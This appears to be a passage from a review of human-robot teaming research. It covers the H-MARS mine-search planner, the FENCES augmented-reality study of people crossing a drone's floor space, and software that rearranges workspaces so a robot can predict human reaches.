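MARS becomes too slow in large areas because it reconsiders every square each time it makes a plan. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Explainable Decision Support for Human-Robot Teams* (Tabrez, Luebbers and colleagues, 2024) proposes H-MARS, which groups squares into regions, chooses a region and then plans a route within it. In his thesis, Luebbers tests H-MARS in a simulated city district with 22,182 passable squares and 67 mines. With one drone and a limit of five minutes, H-MARS guided a simulated person to 8.8% of the mines on average, compared with 6.9% for a simpler search method and none for MARS. The simulated person obeyed every instruction, but the headset players had strayed from the arrow on about one move in five. Luebbers designed a study in which real people would use H-MARS with no heatmap, a heatmap of every square, or one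 that switches between regions and squares. His thesis reports no results from it, and the abstract of a 2025 talk on this research, *Explainable Decision Support and Justification for Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, mentions none.

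## Can augmented reality keep people and robots out of each other's way?

The drone and the mines in the MARS experiment were virtual, so players could ignore an arrow without getting hurt. People who share a floor with a real drone can collide with it. Factories usually prevent collisions with cages, fences or sensors that stop a robot when someone comes near, but these measures slow the work down. An AR headset could instead mark which parts of the floor are open to a person at each moment.

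Researchers had already tried colouring the space around a robot. *A Survey of Augmented Reality for Human–Robot Collaboration* describes a car-assembly system by Makris and colleagues that showed the robot's workspace in red and the operator's safe area in green. The system did not respond if an operator walked into the robot's path.

Chang, Luebbers and colleagues (2023), in *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*, studied whether people respect such markings. They built FENCES (Facilitation of Efficient Nonverbal Collocated Environment Safety), which divides a floor between a person and a drone. Most earlier research on drones near people assumed that the drone should give way, but FENCES relies on the person to accommodate the drone.

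### A floor in red, blue and yellow

The person wears a HoloLens 2 and sees a 3-by-5 grid on the floor, with squares 1.5 metres wide. Red squares belong to the drone, blue squares to the person and yellow squares to no one. The researchers used blue instead of green because people had trouble telling green from yellow in the headset. Eight parts bins stand along two sides of the grid, and the person's worktable is at one end. To fetch a part, the person uses a finger gesture to select the label floating above a bin. Once the system grants the request, a path of blue squares leads to that bin.

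In the experiment, a real quadcopter flew around the room and stopped at bins as if it were checking stock. The experimenters had scripted its destinations, the floor colours and the expected requests, so it wasn't negotiating for space. The study therefore tests how people respond to a robot that seems to control the floor, not a method for dividing the floor.

Twenty science and engineering students built a small model from toy blocks, which they had to collect in a fixed order. They were told to walk only on blue squares, but not why the others were off limits. Half of them shared the floor with the drone, so they could often see it using the red area. The other half took turns with it, so while they walked, the drone hovered at its base at the far end of the grid, and the red squares had no obvious purpose.

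Chang and colleagues expected the turn-taking group to feel safer and to break the rule more often. They also expected people to stray more when the permitted route was long or indirect, and they set up two situations to tempt participants to do so. In one, the drone landed on the floor, which made a shortcut look less risky. In the other, participants who reached Bin 4 had no permitted way back for 60 seconds, because the route behind them turned red and only the squares along the far edge stayed blue.

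### Five people crossed

During the trap, five participants (25%) walked home across red and yellow squares. One of them had also cut corners on indirect routes and took a shortcut while the drone was on the floor. In the questionnaire afterwards, five people agreed that they had deviated from the path, with the same split between the groups. They seem to have understood the display and chosen to ignore it.

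They gave different reasons. One person in the turn-taking group said, "I can see that it's safe". Someone who shared the floor with the drone thought the display had failed and said, "It seemed like there was a glitch so I broke the rule". Another participant expected to outrun the drone.

After the path vanished, eleven of the 20 selected the "Home" label, either from impatience or because they assumed a malfunction. Seven considered requesting another bin to make a new path appear, and two considered walking around the outside of the grid. When the researchers asked why the path had vanished, nine people thought the drone was claiming the area and seven suspected a software problem. These explanations were not significantly related to what people then did.

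It was reasonable to suspect a fault, because the motion-capture cameras had trouble tracking two participants. As a result, the experimenters sometimes had to advance the system by hand, and the floor colours didn't always change promptly. Some people also struggled with the selection gesture.

| Result | Shared floor (10 people) | Turn-taking (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed forbidden squares in the trap | 2 | 3 |
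| Approximate length of the task | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Mean distance from the drone | 3.7 metres | 4.4 metres |
| "I felt safe throughout the exercise" | 3 rated it 4, 7 rated it 5 | 3 rated it 4, 7 rated it 5 |
| "I thought the robot was fair" (mean) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| "I liked the way I interacted with the AR device" (mean) | 4.7 | 3.8 |

Everyone rated their safety 4 or 5 out of 5, and the two groups' ratings had identical distributions. Chang and colleagues found it remarkable that people felt as safe near a moving drone as when it waited at its base. However, the mean distances differed by only 0.7 metres, and the ratings were so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference. Each person also gave only one rating for the whole exercise, so the ratings can't show how people felt when the drone was closest.

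The people who shared the floor rated the drone significantly fairer and liked the headset interaction significantly more, although both groups used the same interface. The longer waits in the turn-taking group probably explain some of the difference. The researchers suggest that people may be willing to give up safety for fairness, but no participant had to choose between the two arrangements.

### Was it over-trust?

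Chang and colleagues call the 25% rate alarming for a safety system. With only 20 people, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. Even 11% would be a serious problem in a warehouse. But the rate comes from a single staged event in which people were stranded without an explanation, so it doesn't show how often workers would cross when they have a permitted route. The difference between two people and three is also too small to show whether a visible reason for the red squares matters.

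The researchers took the result as support for their prediction about long and indirect routes. The trap is weak evidence for that prediction because it left people with no route at all. Someone who would accept a long detour might still refuse to stand and wait for an unknown time.

The experiment also had no comparison without AR. The researchers wanted to see how people responded to the coloured floor, and they considered it too dangerous to let people walk near the drone with no sign of which space it would use. They could have compared the headset with another signal, such as coloured lights or spoken permission. Without such a comparison, the study can't show that the headset made people less careful, so Luebbers goes beyond the evidence when he writes in his thesis that FENCES "generates an overly inflated sense of safety".

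Experimenters were in the room throughout, behind protective netting. Their presence may have made participants more obedient, or reassured them that somebody would step in before they got hurt. Students in a supervised university experiment may have had a good reason to feel safe that a warehouse worker would not have.

The researchers interpret the crossings as a sign of over-trust, which means relying on a system more than its reliability or the risk warrants. They cite an emergency evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues, in which people followed a robot even after it had misled them. Over-trust led those people to obey the robot, whereas the people who crossed the FENCES floor were disobeying.

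Chang and colleagues partly resolve this by separating trust in the drone from trust in the display. They say the five people trusted the drone to keep behaving as it had before, while "distrusting the floor colors". Four others trusted the system to restore their path and waited. Anyone who fully trusted the display would have stayed on the blue squares, so "over-trust" describes at most how the five people viewed the drone. Some of them may just have trusted their own judgement of where it was and how fast it could move.

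The distinction affects what a designer should do. A person who thinks the drone is harmless needs to know that it could move suddenly, while a person who thinks the display has frozen needs evidence that it is still working. Over-trusting the display would be a different danger, since a person might step onto a blue square without looking when the drone had drifted off course. The experimenters didn't test for this because they never made a blue square unsafe.

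### Should the drone seem more intelligent?

Eleven participants wanted more insight into the drone's intent, priorities or plans. Chang and colleagues meant the red squares to show where the drone was and would soon go, but the squares don't show when it will arrive or leave. Four participants asked for a timer showing the remaining wait, similar to the arrival and departure times in the NavPoints drone display. Two wanted a marker for the drone's position. But more graphics could also get in the way. One man said the grid made it hard to see the drone, which made him feel less safe.

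The researchers are unsure whether extra information would improve compliance. People who could see the drone's plan might wait more patiently, or might use it to choose their own route across the red squares. Crossing based on accurate information could be safer than crossing based on a guess, but it would still be unexpected if the robot's plan assumed the person would stay put.

The researchers also counted how often people on the grid checked where the drone was. Participants who rated it as more intelligent checked significantly less often. Because keeping track of a robot while doing another task takes mental effort, the researchers concluded that making a robot seem more intelligent could reduce a worker's cognitive load. But they didn't measure cognitive load, and the correlation doesn't show that people looked less because they thought the drone was intelligent. The graph of this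 correlation also labels its rating scale in the opposite direction from the scale used for the other survey results, which leaves some doubt about whether the people who looked less rated the drone as more or less intelligent.

Even if the finding is correct, fewer checks may be a bad sign, because a worker who stops watching a drone will be slower to notice when it does something unexpected. The researchers recommend briefings to stop people from overestimating the robot's intelligence, which would presumably make them check on it more. A designer could avoid this conflict by adding features that make checking easier without making the drone seem smarter than it is, such as a marker for its position.

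Chang and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Warn people when they deviate, to discourage them from breaking rules for reasons that seem good at the time.
- Brief people on the robot's abilities and limitations during training, so that they don't overestimate its intelligence or trust it too much.
- Show live visual information that helps people understand what the system is doing.
- Train people in what to do when they are uncertain, and give the system the features they need to do it.

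The last recommendation could help in situations like the trap. Eleven people selected "Home" when they were stuck, but the path was set to return only after 60 seconds. A working "Home" request with a countdown would have given them a useful alternative to crossing. The researchers didn't test any of the four recommendations. A warning may have little effect on someone who already believes the display is broken, so the drone would still need to stop or move away when a person enters its space.

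### Making a person's goal easier to predict

A robot can also avoid people by predicting where they will go. FENCES knows where a person is going because the person requests a bin, but people sharing a table with a robot arm can't conveniently announce every reach. The robot has to infer the goal from the first part of the movement, and reaches towards two objects that are close together look much the same at first.

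*Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung, Luebbers and colleagues, 2024) describes software that changes a table so that people's natural movements reveal their goals. It rearranges the objects and adds virtual barriers, which people see through a headset and are supposed to reach around. People can still choose any object, or change their minds halfway. They could also make a reach more legible, or easier to read early on, by exaggerating it, but that would be slow and awkward. Hayes's publications include *Enhancing agent safety through autonomous environment adaptation* from 2015, so the idea of altering a robot's surroundings was not new to him.

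To score a layout, the software uses a formula that Dragan and colleagues published in 2013. Suppose a hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. The probability that it is heading for goal G is

Pr(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[C(S→Q) + C\*(Q→G) − C\*(S→G)])

where C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far, and C\* is the cost of the cheapest route between two points. The expression in square brackets is the detour the person would have made if G were the goal. The larger the detour, the less likely the goal.

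Suppose the hand is on the shortest route to cube A, and reaching cube B from there would add a detour of 1. The formula gives A a probability of about 0.73 and B about 0.27. If a barrier increases the detour to B from 1 to 3, the probability of A rises to about 0.95. The robot can then choose a cube with much less risk of reaching for the same one as the person.

When the formula gives the correct goal the highest probability, the layout's score is the gap between that probability and the next highest. In the illustration, the barrier raises the score from 0.46 to 0.91. If the formula gives a wrong goal the highest probability, the score is a penalty proportional to the length of the movement so far, so later mistakes receive larger penalties. The software adds up these scores for every possible goal at each stage of the task, across every permitted order of steps. For example, when someone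 sets a table, the fork and the spoon may both be possible goals once the plate is in place.

There are far too many layouts to check, so Tung and colleagues use a search method called MAP-Elites. It generates random layouts, sorts them into categories by features such as the number of barriers and the order of the objects, and keeps the highest-scoring layout in each category. It then repeatedly picks one of these, tries small changes such as moving an object or adding a barrier, and saves any improvement. Keeping many layouts helps because the best final design may develop from one that scored poorly overall at first.

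### Did the new layouts help the robot?

Tung and colleagues first tested the method in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, with 20 online players and no headset. Each person played alone in four kitchens. One had a random layout with a middling legibility score. The software designed the other three for short walking distances, for legibility, or for both. The researchers then used part of each player's path to predict which ingredient or dish station the player was heading for.

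Predictions in the most legible kitchen were either significantly more accurate than in the next best kitchen or about as accurate, except when the predictor had seen 30% of the path. The scoring rule penalized late mistakes more heavily, so the search sacrificed accuracy at that point to improve later predictions. A different penalty might be better for a robot that must react early.

The tabletop experiment was closer to the intended use. Twelve people aged 19 to 31 worked with a Sawyer arm to arrange cubes in two columns. The person reached first, and the robot picked another cube once it had predicted the person's choice with enough confidence. The baseline layout ordered the cubes by colour and shape. The software produced three alternatives by moving the cubes, adding barriers, or doing both. A HoloLens 2 showed the 30 cm by 1 cm barriers in cyan with red outlines. Each person made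 eight reaches in each layout, in a varied order.

The robot's prediction model learned the average hand position at successive moments of a reach toward each cube, and how much the positions varied. In the layout with both changes, it was significantly more accurate than in the baseline when it had seen less than half of a reach. It also needed less training, with about 90% accuracy after using half of the training data. Guessing the cube nearest to the hand worked worse in every layout, even at the end of the reach.

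Predictions improved because people's hand positions varied less. Compared with the baseline, the models' total variance in hand position was about 17% lower with rearranged cubes alone, 45% lower with barriers alone and 61% lower with both.

These results are good evidence that a layout can make people's reaches easier to classify, but weaker evidence of how accurate the model would be for a new worker. Tung and colleagues balanced the training and test data by goal, but they don't report keeping each person's reaches in only one set. If the model was trained on some of a person's reaches and tested on others, its accuracy for a new person could be lower.

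*Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, predicted that these layouts would improve teamwork, safety and people's ratings of the robot. The 2024 experiments measured how accurately a model predicted people's goals. They didn't test trust, and the 2024 paper reports no collision rates or task times. Tung and colleagues leave to future research how people experience the layouts, including whether complicated ones increase mental effort. They also suggest testing whether people keep moving legibly after the barriers are gone.

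They also don't report how often people reached through a barrier. The FENCES study shows why this matters, because a virtual barrier can't physically stop a hand, and a person who ignores one may move in a way that isn't in the model's training data. Another weakness of both systems, according to Luebbers, is that they decide what to show people "while providing little to no rationale". The csauthors.net list of Hayes's publications, which runs to 2025, includes no later paper whose title describes a study of people and robots sharing space in AR.
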